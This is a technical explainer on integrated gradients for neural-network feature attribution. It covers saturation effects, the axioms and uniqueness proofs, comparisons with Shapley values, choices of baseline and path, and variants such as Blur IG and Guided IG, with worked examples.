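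They also prove, more generally, that if scaling the input by α multiplies the output by αᵏ, then IG is gradient × input divided by k. For example, f = x₁²x₂ has k = 3. At (1, 1) its slopes are 2 and 1, so gradient × input gives scores of 2 and 1, which add up to three times the output. IG gives 2/3 and 1/3.

Almost all networks in use have biases, and these can make a large difference. Hesse and colleagues trained three well-known image classifiers with and without them. They measured the average relative difference between gradient × input and IG, and the share of test images for which the correct class was among the network's five best guesses:

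| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from the numerical approximation of IG. Someone building a new network can therefore leave out the biases and get IG scores from one backward pass, though accuracy drops slightly. For an existing network with biases, gradient × input is a poor substitute for IG.

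### Features equal to the baseline

Like gradient × input, IG always gives a zero score to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels score zero when the baseline is black, even if the network relies on them.

For example, let F = x₂(1 − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, and take the input (0, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 1, and it would be 0 if the first pixel were white. But IG assigns 0 to the first pixel and 1 to the second. The simple gradient is (−1, 1), which does show that brightening the first pixel would lower the output.

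The zero is correct because IG explains the change in output between baseline and input, and a feature that is the same in both cannot contribute to that change. It misleads users who take it to mean that the network does not use the feature. A different baseline could give the black pixels nonzero scores, but pixels that match the new baseline would get zero.

### Ties

IG is sometimes undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of F = max(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The two features are equal at every point on the line, so the whole line runs along a kink. Raising one feature slightly raises the output, but lowering it has no effect because the other feature is still at the maximum. Neither slope exists anywhere on the line, so IG has no slopes to integrate.

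A computer program would still return numbers, but they would depend on how the programmer wrote the maximum. The usual convention treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0. Writing max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ would then give all the credit to x₂, while writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ would give it all to x₁. Both results add up to 1, so both pass the check on the total. Such ties could arise in real images with areas of uniform colour, since many image networks take the maximum over neighbouring positions.

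The scores are also unstable near a tie. At (1, 0.999), x₁ is larger all along the line, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. At (0.999, 1), the scores are reversed. *IG2* (2024) uses the same function to criticise the straight line, because the smaller feature's slope is zero all along it. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLUs or maxima, there may be no limit on how fast the scores change with the input. If the network's slopes are bounded and change gradually, the scores change gradually too.

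### Flat stretches of the line

In the example with min(1, x₁ + 0.5x₂), the part of the line where the output is flat adds nothing to the scores because both slopes are zero there. In a real network, the output can stay flat along the line while the individual slopes are large, if their effects cancel. These slopes still count toward each feature's average.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much the flat part contributes to the scores. For each image, they split the integral at the point on the line where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, an image classifier, that point was on average only 28% of the way along the line. Averaged over 2,500 images, the scores from the flat part were about 2.5 times as large as those from the part before it, although only a tenth of the logit's total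 change happened there. The ratio was about 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19.

The maps from the two parts also differed. Their similarity was 0.26 for Inception-v3, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. The full IG map was closer to the map from the flat part (0.88) than to the map from the rising part (0.63). This undermines the usual explanation that IG works because it captures the slopes where the output is changing.

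Miglani and colleagues think the flat part contributes mostly noise. Maps from the flat part looked noisier, changed more when they altered the image slightly, and were worse at ranking pixels in a test that removed pixels and recorded the effect on the output. Maps from the rising part alone did better than full IG on both measures. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reaches a similar view from the slopes along the line. For one image, the slopes at α = 0.02 alone gave what the paper considers an excellent explanation. *IDGI* (2023) also finds noise in the individual steps of the sum and distinguishes this noise from numerical error.

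However, a flat output does not prove that the slopes are noise. Suppose we add 3x₁ − 3x₂ to the function min(1, x₁ + 0.5x₂). The two added terms cancel everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2), because x₁ and x₂ are equal there, so the outputs along the line don't change. But the IG scores change from 0.67 and 0.33 to 6.67 and −5.67. These large scores reflect two real, opposing effects that a user would probably want to know about.

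Using only the rising part also changes what the scores explain. The integral from α = 0 to α = 0.28 is exactly the IG score for a picture 28% of the way from the baseline to the photograph, so it explains the logit for that faded copy. This may be acceptable if the two pictures have nearly the same logit, but the network may compute it differently for each.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit sometimes reduces the problem, because the slopes of a probability shrink as it approaches 1. Miglani and colleagues warn that this works only if the network is confident on the flat part. They recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the line. If the output levels off early while the gradient stays large, they suggest computing the scores for the rising part separately and comparing them with the full IG scores.

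## The axioms and whether they single out integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by showing that it satisfies a list of axioms and arguing that no other method of its kind does. The claim that IG satisfies the axioms is well supported, but the argument that it is unique has two gaps, which later papers close by adding axioms.

### The six axioms

Each axiom concerns the scores for a function F, an input x and a baseline x′.

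- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Nothing else can have caused the change.
- Dummy, also called sensitivity(b): a feature on which F does not depend gets a score of zero, because it cannot have contributed.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Training can arrive at different weights for the same function, and such accidents should not affect the explanation.
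- Linearity: the scores for aF + bG are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. If a system averages the outputs of several networks, its attributions should be the average of theirs.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). A user can then read each score as a share of the change in the output.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. They play the same role, so there is no reason to favour one.

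| Axiom | Simple gradient | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | No: for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the only feature scores 0 | No: same example | Yes |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes, if the user keeps the signs | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No: for F = 3x at x = 2, the score is 3 but the output is 6 above its value at 0 | No: in the ReLU example, the score is 0 but the output changes by 1 | Yes |
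| Symmetry preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three methods satisfy implementation invariance because they depend only on the slopes of the function, which are the same for any network that computes it. The simple gradient's two failures matter only to someone who reads its scores as shares of the output.

The entries for IG assume that the slopes exist almost everywhere on the line from baseline to input. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that completeness needs slightly more. A curve known as Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. The usual networks avoid this problem because their outputs have a maximum rate of change.

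### Two networks, one function

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both violate implementation invariance. They work backwards through the network, but neither uses ordinary slopes. DeepLIFT's basic rule replaces each ReLU's slope with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in the ReLU's input, both measured between the baseline and the input being explained. LRP passes the output score back layer by layer, and each unit divides what it receives among its own inputs.

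Sundararajan and colleagues apply them to two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks have the same output for every input. If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal, and if x₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0. Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT's ratio is one half. The first feature adds 3 to the outer ReLU's input and the second subtracts 1, so their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The first feature adds 2 and the second subtracts 1, so their scores are 2 and −1.

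Both pairs of scores add up to 1, but a user who compared them would think the features matter more in g. LRP also gives different scores for the two networks. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because their outputs rise only on the second half of the line, where the slopes are 1 and −1.

### The argument from cost sharing

An older method in economics uses the same formula as IG. Suppose several participants place demands x₁, …, xₙ on a shared project that costs F(x), and they need a rule for dividing the cost. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in which all the demands grow in proportion from zero to their final values. Each participant pays their demand multiplied by their average marginal cost along the way. This marginal cost is the slope of F with respect to the participant's demand, so the method is IG with a baseline of zero.

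Growing all the demands in proportion is only one way to get from zero to x. A path method can follow any route γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1. It gives feature i the score

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes along the route. Every path method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The total is the same for all routes between the same two points, but the split among the features can differ.

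Sundararajan and colleagues argue for uniqueness in two steps. They first state that path methods are the only methods that satisfy these four axioms, and then that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. For the first step, they cite a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004 and give no proof of their own.

The axioms plausibly lead to something like a path method. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the linearity and dummy axioms are enough to make a feature's score depend only on the input, the baseline and the slope of F with respect to that feature. Suppose F and G have the same slope with respect to xᵢ everywhere. Then F − G does not depend on xᵢ, so dummy gives xᵢ a score of zero for F − G. By linearity, that score is the difference between xᵢ's scores for F and G, so the two scores are equal.

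By Friedman's theorem, the rules that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction on the way from baseline to input.

The theorem applies under conditions that are natural for costs. Zero demand costs nothing, a larger demand never lowers the cost, and the cost function is smooth. The baseline is always zero, and no participant's share can be negative. Networks meet few of these conditions. Raising a pixel's value may well lower the output, so an attribution method has to allow negative scores.

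### Paths that double back

Lundstrom and colleagues show that, as a result, the first step of the argument is false if "path methods" means averages of monotone paths, as it does in Friedman's theorem. Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path makes a detour around three sides of a square:

| Stretch of the path | What changes | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
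|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | x₂ rises while x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | x₁ rises while x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | x₂ falls while x₁ = 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | 1 | −1 |

The scores correctly add up to zero, since the output is 0 at both ends of the path, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But x₁x₂ never falls when either feature rises within the square, so a monotone path could not produce a negative score. Friedman's conditions exclude the detour because they do not allow negative shares, but the four axioms do not exclude it once negative scores are allowed.

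The scores can be arbitrarily large. For the same function and the input (1, 1), if the path goes clockwise around the square ten times before it follows the diagonal, each lap adds 1 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 1 from the score of x₂. The final scores are 10.5 and −9.5 instead of IG's 0.5 and 0.5, and they still add up to 1.

Attributions along a detour can also satisfy completeness but violate sensitivity(a). Sundararajan and colleagues write that completeness implies sensitivity(a), because if only one feature changes, it must receive the whole difference in output. This holds for monotone paths, where unchanged features always score zero. But with F = x₁(1 − x₂) and the three-sided detour from (0, 0) to (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, although only x₁ differs between the baseline and the input.

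Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first step with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. They prove that, for smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods.

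The proof converts a network into a function that behaves like a cost function. It shifts the baseline to zero, reverses any features that decrease, and adds a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. This is possible because the slopes of a smooth function are bounded on a bounded region. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. Dummy and completeness determine the linear function's scores, which are its weights times the changes in the features. By linearity, subtracting these from the sum's scores gives the network's scores. The result also extends to networks with ReLUs and maxima, provided the scores exist and the paths do not run along kinks.

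Without the extra axiom, it is still unknown whether every method that satisfies the original four is at least an average of path methods. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that it is, with a limit on the length of the paths so that the average exists.

### Symmetry does not force a straight line

The second step of the argument fails for a different reason. Symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In their proof, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, so every pair of features meets this condition, but in most photographs few pairs of pixels do.

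Lerma and Lucas show that symmetry requires two features with the same starting value and the same final value to be equal at every point on the path. This restriction does not apply to features whose starting or final values differ. To see why it is needed, take F = x₁x₂ and draw a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with x₁ on the horizontal axis. The score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it, so a path that bulges upwards gives x₁ the higher score.

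A simple counterexample appears in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, where Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the path

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^pᵢ, with pᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

for features between 0 and 1. Two features with equal values in the input and in the baseline have the same exponent, so they move together and the method preserves symmetry. Otherwise the path usually bends.

Take F = x₁x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0.5). The exponents are 1 and 0.25, so the path is x₁ = t and x₂ = 0.5 × t^0.25, with t going from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and integrating it along the path gives x₁ an attribution of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The output at the input is 0.5, which leaves 0.1 for x₂. IG gives 0.25 to each. The curved path is monotone and its attributions satisfy all six axioms, so these axioms do not single out IG even among monotone path methods.

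Lerma and Lucas give their own counterexample, in which a quadratic term bends the path. This path is not always monotone, although they say it is. From (0, 0) to (0.1, 1), for example, the first feature initially moves below zero. The path with exponents avoids this problem. Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines, which they consider the simplest choice.

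Despite these results, the 2017 claim still appears in recent work. Sarpong and Commey write that the six axioms single out IG within the classes of methods the original papers considered, but the path with exponents shows that this is wrong.

A stronger version of symmetry still does not single out IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered an axiom that also covers features with different values. If F is symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline must swap their scores. Another method can satisfy this axiom by using the straight line for every baseline and input except one pair and its mirror image. For example, the path from (1, 0) to (2, 1) can go through (2, 0), as long as the path from (0, 1) to (1, 2) goes through (0, 2). For x₁x₂, the first path gives scores of 0 and 2, whereas IG gives 0.5 and 1.5.

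### Changing the units

Adding an axiom about units, affine scale invariance, does single out integrated gradients. If a feature is converted from degrees Fahrenheit to degrees Celsius, and the model and baseline are adjusted to match, the scores must stay the same. The axiom covers any change of units that multiplies a feature by a non-zero constant and adds another constant.

The path with exponents fails this test because its scores depend on the choice of unit. If we measure x₂ in units half as large, its final value is 1 instead of 0.5. The function becomes x₁x₂/2, and the output is still 0.5. But both exponents are now 1, so the path is straight and the scores change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

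Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. We can choose units that make every feature 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. In these units, all features start at the same value and end at the same value, so symmetry forces them to move together along a straight line. Converting back to the original units stretches and shifts the line but leaves it straight.

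Gradient × input also satisfies affine scale invariance if it multiplies the slope by the feature's difference from the baseline, because the changes in the difference and the slope cancel. If it multiplies the slope by the feature's value instead, adding a constant changes the scores, as it did for the networks with shifted pixel values. The simple gradient violates the axiom because it depends on the feature's units. A slope per degree Celsius is 1.8 times the slope per degree Fahrenheit, so the ranking of temperature against other features depends on which unit is used. This is less of a problem for the pixels of a photograph, which normally share one scale. The axiom also has less intuitive appeal there, since nobody would change the units of a single pixel.

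### Shapley values

The result above covers methods that use a single path. Methods that average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, and the best known is the Shapley value. Computing it involves switching the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values and recording how much each switch changes the output. A feature's score is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all possible orders. Each order corresponds to a monotone path along the edges of a box, so for n features the Shapley value is the average of the scores from n! paths.

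Shapley values and IG can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). When the features switch from baseline to input one at a time, the minimum stays at 0 until the second switch, so the second feature gets the whole change of 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of one half. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller feature, so F has a non-zero slope only in x₁, and IG gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

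A small decrease in x₁ lowers the output, while x₂ could fall from 3 to 1 without any effect, which supports IG. But setting either feature to zero removes the whole output, which supports the equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective. The Shapley values are also more stable near a tie, staying equal for this function while IG can shift all the credit from one feature to the other.

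Sundararajan and colleagues prefer IG partly because it needs less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so switching them one at a time in even a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the network, compared with 20 to 300 gradients for IG. They also suspect that images with only some pixels switched may be very different from the training data. These are good practical reasons, but they do not show that the equal split is wrong.

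### Other sets of axioms

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give sets of axioms that exclude the Shapley value without restricting the choice to single paths:

| Methods considered | Axioms | What satisfies them |
|---|---|---|
| All | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Averages of monotone path methods |
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | IG |
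| All | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | IG |
| All, for smooth functions | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | IG |
| All, for smooth functions | Linearity, the rule for products of powers, continuity | IG |

Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, if two people put $1 and $3 into the same fund, they should split the payout 1 to 3.

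Suppose the payout is min(1, x₁ + x₂), the second investment is three times the first, and either alone is enough to reach the maximum. IG gives them 0.25 and 0.75, as proportionality requires. The Shapley value gives each one half, because it averages over both orders of investing and whichever investment comes first gets full credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the proportionality axiom seems more natural for investments than for the features of a network.

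Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change, which are the scores divided by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If one function's slope with respect to feature i never exceeds another function's slope with respect to feature j, then the first function's score per unit of i must not exceed the second's score per unit of j. Features that do not change must get a score of zero. In the fund example, the slopes with respect to the two investments are always equal, so the scores per dollar must be equal too. IG gives both investments 0.25 per dollar, while the Shapley value gives one 0.5 per dollar and the other about 0.17.

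With a baseline of zero, the rule for products of powers directly fixes the scores for functions such as x₁²x₂. Each feature's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. Sums of such products can approximate a more complicated smooth function, and continuity requires the approximations' scores to converge to the scores for that function.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate how IG differs from the Shapley value with F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2). IG attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature half, an equal split they call naive. Raising x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x₂ by 1% increases it by only 1%. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

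The last two results are for smooth functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the one based on symmetric monotonicity to networks with ReLUs, either by adding non-decreasing positivity or by replacing slopes with ratios of small changes. They also show that replacing every ReLU with increasingly close smooth approximations makes the IG scores converge to those of the original network, provided the line does not run along a kink.

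Several proofs that IG is unique are correct, but each needs at least one axiom that rules out reasonable alternatives. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method. They suggest using the less common axioms to decide where IG is appropriate, and expect that other situations will call for properties that IG lacks.

### Changing the coordinates

Another argument for the straight line applies when we attribute a later value in a network to the values in an earlier hidden layer. We can describe the hidden layer's values using different axes, just as we can describe a position on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. If one axis points from the baseline to the actual values, only the coordinate along that axis has changed, so it should get all the credit. IG always gives it all the credit, because IG gives zero to any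 coordinate that equals its baseline.

The next step in the argument is that, by Friedman's theorem, any other method must be an average that includes bent monotone paths. A bent path moves along one of the other axes and back. For a suitable function, this movement receives a positive score, and the argument depends on the assumption that monotone paths cannot produce negative scores to cancel it.

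A two-feature example shows what is right about this. Let s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/2, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Then s is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, while d is 0 at both. The path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ takes d from 0 to 0.5 and back. For F = s(1 − d²), this path gives 11/12 to s and 1/12 to d. The path that raises x₂ first gives the same scores, so averaging the two still gives 1/12 to d. IG gives 1 to s and 0 to d.

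The proof still needs correcting. Friedman's theorem applies to networks only under an extra condition, such as non-decreasing positivity. The claim that the bent paths never produce negative scores is also false. These paths are monotone in x₁ and x₂ but not in d, which moves away from zero and returns. For F = sd, the path that raises x₁ first gives d a score of −1/4 and the other path gives it 1/4, so their average is zero.

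This second error is harmless in the example, because one function without cancellation is enough to rule out a method. For F = s(1 − d²), the score of d is the integral of d² with respect to s. This integral is positive for every monotone path that leaves the straight line.

A more serious problem is that one can recompute the paths in the new coordinates. In s and d, only s changes, so the recomputed Shapley value gives s all the credit and passes the test. The argument excludes the Shapley value only if the same paths must be used in every coordinate system. That requirement nearly assumes a straight line, since no other path is monotone in every choice of axes.

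The argument is also weak for photographs, because the user wants to know about the pixels, not arbitrary combinations of them. In a hidden layer the choice of axes is less obvious, although ReLUs act on each unit separately, which is a reason to use the individual units as axes. For a single input, the special axes make the attribution uninformative, because one coordinate gets the whole change in the output whatever the network does.

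### Whether completeness is worth wanting

Most of these results assume completeness, but that axiom is disputable. One objection is that when features act jointly, there may be no sensible way to divide the change in output among them. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, IG gives each feature a score of one half, so the scores add up to the change of 1, but removing either feature alone also lowers the output by 1. The same objection applies to Shapley values and to dividing credit for a joint decision among several people.

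The reply is that attributions need some kind of normalisation. If nothing fixes their total, it is unclear in what sense they divide up the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness less important when the network only has to pick the most likely label, and most useful when the output matters as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. Someone who asks why a premium is $200 above a reference case may want a list of amounts that add up to $200.

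However, scores can have a clear meaning without adding up to a fixed total. The effect of removing a feature is in units of the output, and measuring it takes one extra run of the network per feature. A user who wants to know what happens without a feature is better off measuring that directly. Completeness can even make such questions harder to answer. According to an impossibility theorem, complete and linear methods can fail to predict how a model responds when a feature changes.

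A related objection is that IG gives slopes near the baseline the same weight as slopes near the input. With a black baseline, the network's behaviour on an almost black version of a photograph therefore affects the explanation. But a method that used only the slopes close to the input could not satisfy completeness in general, because those slopes can all be zero, as they are in the one-ReLU example at x = 2.

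## Choosing the baseline and the path

IG explains the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes which difference it explains. Different paths from the baseline to the input can also divide the same difference among the input features in different ways.

### One photograph, three baselines

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gave the first pixel in F = x₂(1 − x₁) a score of zero, but other baselines can change that result. Here x₁ can represent the brightness of a pixel on the blackbird, and x₂ that of a pixel in the white sky behind it. The photograph is then (0, 1), and F outputs 1.

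With a white baseline, only the bird pixel changes. Its slope, −x₂, is −1 all along the line, and its value changes by −1, so its score is 1. With a grey baseline, both pixels change, and each gets part of the credit.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the bird pixel | Score of the sky pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

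All three answers are correct. Turning a black picture into the photograph requires brightening the sky, and turning a white picture into it requires darkening the bird. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores account for nearly the whole output. That counts against grey here but does not help to choose between black and white.

The common baselines differ in what they take the absence of a feature to mean:

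| Baseline | What absence means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | The pixel has that colour | Pixels that already have the colour score zero |
| Blurred copy of the input | Fine detail is gone | Areas that blurring leaves unchanged, such as clear sky, score zero |
| Random noise | The value is arbitrary | The scores depend on the random draw |
| Mean of the dataset | The feature has its average value | Features with average values score zero |
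| Sampled training inputs | The feature has some value found in the data | One needs many baselines |

A mean baseline suits questions such as why a patient's predicted risk differs from that of someone with average test results. It is harder to justify for photographs, because the mean of many photographs is a blurry grey image.

Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee compared such baselines on an image classifier in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). They found none that was clearly best, because each baseline reflects a different assumption about what a missing feature is.

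*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) also found no overall winner. It tested whether IG gives higher scores to pixels inside the region that people had marked as the object or as signs of disease. It measured the chance that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

| Images | Black | Average of black and white | Average of two random baselines |
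|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images photographs | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retinas | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

Random baselines did best on photographs and worst on retinal images. But the measure only shows whether a map highlights the marked region. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, scored 0.606 on Open Images, higher than IG with any of these baselines.

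### Averaging over many baselines

Gabriel Erion and colleagues (2021) proposed expected gradients, which average the IG scores over baselines drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here E is the average over random baselines x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. To estimate it, one draws a training input as the baseline and a value of α, computes the gradient at the resulting point, and multiplies each slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, then averages the results over many draws. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, note that a single value of α per baseline works well, so 200 draws require as many gradients as IG with 200 steps. Halving the random error, however, takes four times as many draws.

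When IG scores are averaged over several baselines, completeness changes form. For each baseline x′, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the averaged scores add up to F(x) − E[F(x′)], which is the network's output for x minus its average output over the baselines.

Suppose the training data for the blackbird network consist of a black picture, a white picture and a copy of the photograph being explained. With these as baselines, the scores for the bird and sky pixels are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so expected gradients give each pixel the average, 1/3. The total is 2/3 because the average output over the three baselines is 1/3. If the data contained more blackbirds, the total would be smaller. Expected gradients explain how the input differs from the training data, so features common to most of the data get little credit.

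A pixel now automatically gets zero attribution only if it matches every baseline. But the images halfway between two photographs look like double exposures, unlike anything in the training data.

### Why a straight line collects noise

The paths from other baselines also pass through unusual pictures. A path from a black baseline begins with almost black copies of the photograph, and one from a noise baseline passes through copies covered in static. Training does little to control the network's gradients on such pictures.

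Miglani and colleagues found that large gradients can also add to the scores where the output is flat. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradient was roughly ten or more times as large as its component along the line.

They explain this by the shape of the function around the line. Very close to a point on the line, there are pictures for which the network gives a much higher or lower output, and the large slopes point towards those pictures instead of along the line. Gradients at different points on the line tend to resemble one another, so their unwanted contributions to the scores of individual pixels build up over many steps. If the slopes changed at random, these contributions would tend to average out.

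An alternative called Blur IG starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually reduces the blur. Shawn Xu, Subhashini Venugopalan and Mukund Sundararajan introduced it in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020). It still satisfies completeness, with the blurred copy as the baseline. A pixel's brightness can rise and fall as the blur clears, so the path need not be monotone, and a pixel with the same brightness at both ends of the path can still get a nonzero score.

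In the tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, Blur IG located objects better than IG on Open Images (0.619 against 0.557). On the retinal images and three ImageNet classifiers, the difference was at most 0.023 in either direction. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared the two methods on six newer ImageNet classifiers by measuring how much each map overlapped the marked object. Blur IG did better on three and worse on three. Blur IG also took about six times as long per step as IG.

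### How Guided IG chooses its path

Guided IG, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, lets the path depend on the network. Ideally, they would choose the path with the smallest total of absolute contributions, adding up |slope × movement| over all pixels and all steps. Finding that path would require knowing the function everywhere, so they use a rule that looks only at the current point:

1. Start at the baseline, with every score at zero.
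2. Compute the slope of the output with respect to each pixel at the current point.
3. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
4. Move these pixels towards their final values and leave the others where they are. The size of the move depends on the chosen number of steps.
5. Add slope times movement to the score of each pixel that moved.
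6. Repeat from step 2 until every pixel has its final value.

Pixels with large slopes therefore change later, when much of the picture is in place and their slopes may have shrunk. Each step depends on the one before, so a computer cannot calculate the gradients for one image in parallel. Myana and colleagues measured about 32 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.6 for IG.

The rule can also give an important feature no credit. For F = min(1, x₁ + 0.5x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 2), the slopes start at 1 and 0.5. The rule moves only the feature with the smallest slope at each point, so x₂ moves first and raises the output from 0 to 1 by the time it reaches 2. The output is then at its limit, so moving x₁ has no effect. Guided IG therefore gives x₁, which started with the larger slope, a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, whereas IG gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

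Kapishnikov and colleagues can keep the path closer to the straight line by making it pass through evenly spaced points on that line, called anchors. With one anchor, at (1, 1), the scores in the example become 0.5 and 0.5. With two anchors, they equal the IG scores. In general, adding anchors brings Guided IG closer to IG.

### Which axioms survive

Guided IG satisfies completeness and dummy, as fixed-path methods do. It also satisfies implementation invariance, because its path depends only on the function's gradients. It satisfies sensitivity(a) because the path is monotone. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that the method preserves symmetry, but they leave open whether it satisfies linearity.

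A small example shows that linearity fails. For F = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the two slopes are always equal, so both features move together and each gets 0.5. If we add 0.01x₁, whose own scores are 0.01 and 0, linearity requires the scores for the sum to be 0.51 and 0.5.

At the baseline, however, the slope with respect to x₁ is now 0.01, while the slope with respect to x₂ is still 0. So x₂ moves first, to 1, and its slope stays at 0 because x₁ is still 0. Then x₁ moves with a slope of 1.01. The final scores are 1.01 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so adding a tiny term that does not involve x₂ has removed all of x₂'s credit.

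The scores for a system that averages several networks may therefore differ from the average of the networks' scores. The theorems that single out IG, or averages of monotone paths, do not cover Guided IG, because they either assume linearity or compare paths fixed in advance. The example also shows that a very small change in the network can completely change the explanation.

### Tests of Guided IG

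On three ImageNet classifiers, IG with a black baseline scored 0.629 to 0.669 at locating the marked objects, and Guided IG without anchors scored 0.705 to 0.712. On images of retinas, Guided IG without anchors scored only 0.619, below both IG (0.833) and the edge detector (0.643). With 20 anchors, it scored 0.863 on retinas and kept most of its advantage on photographs, so Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 as a default.

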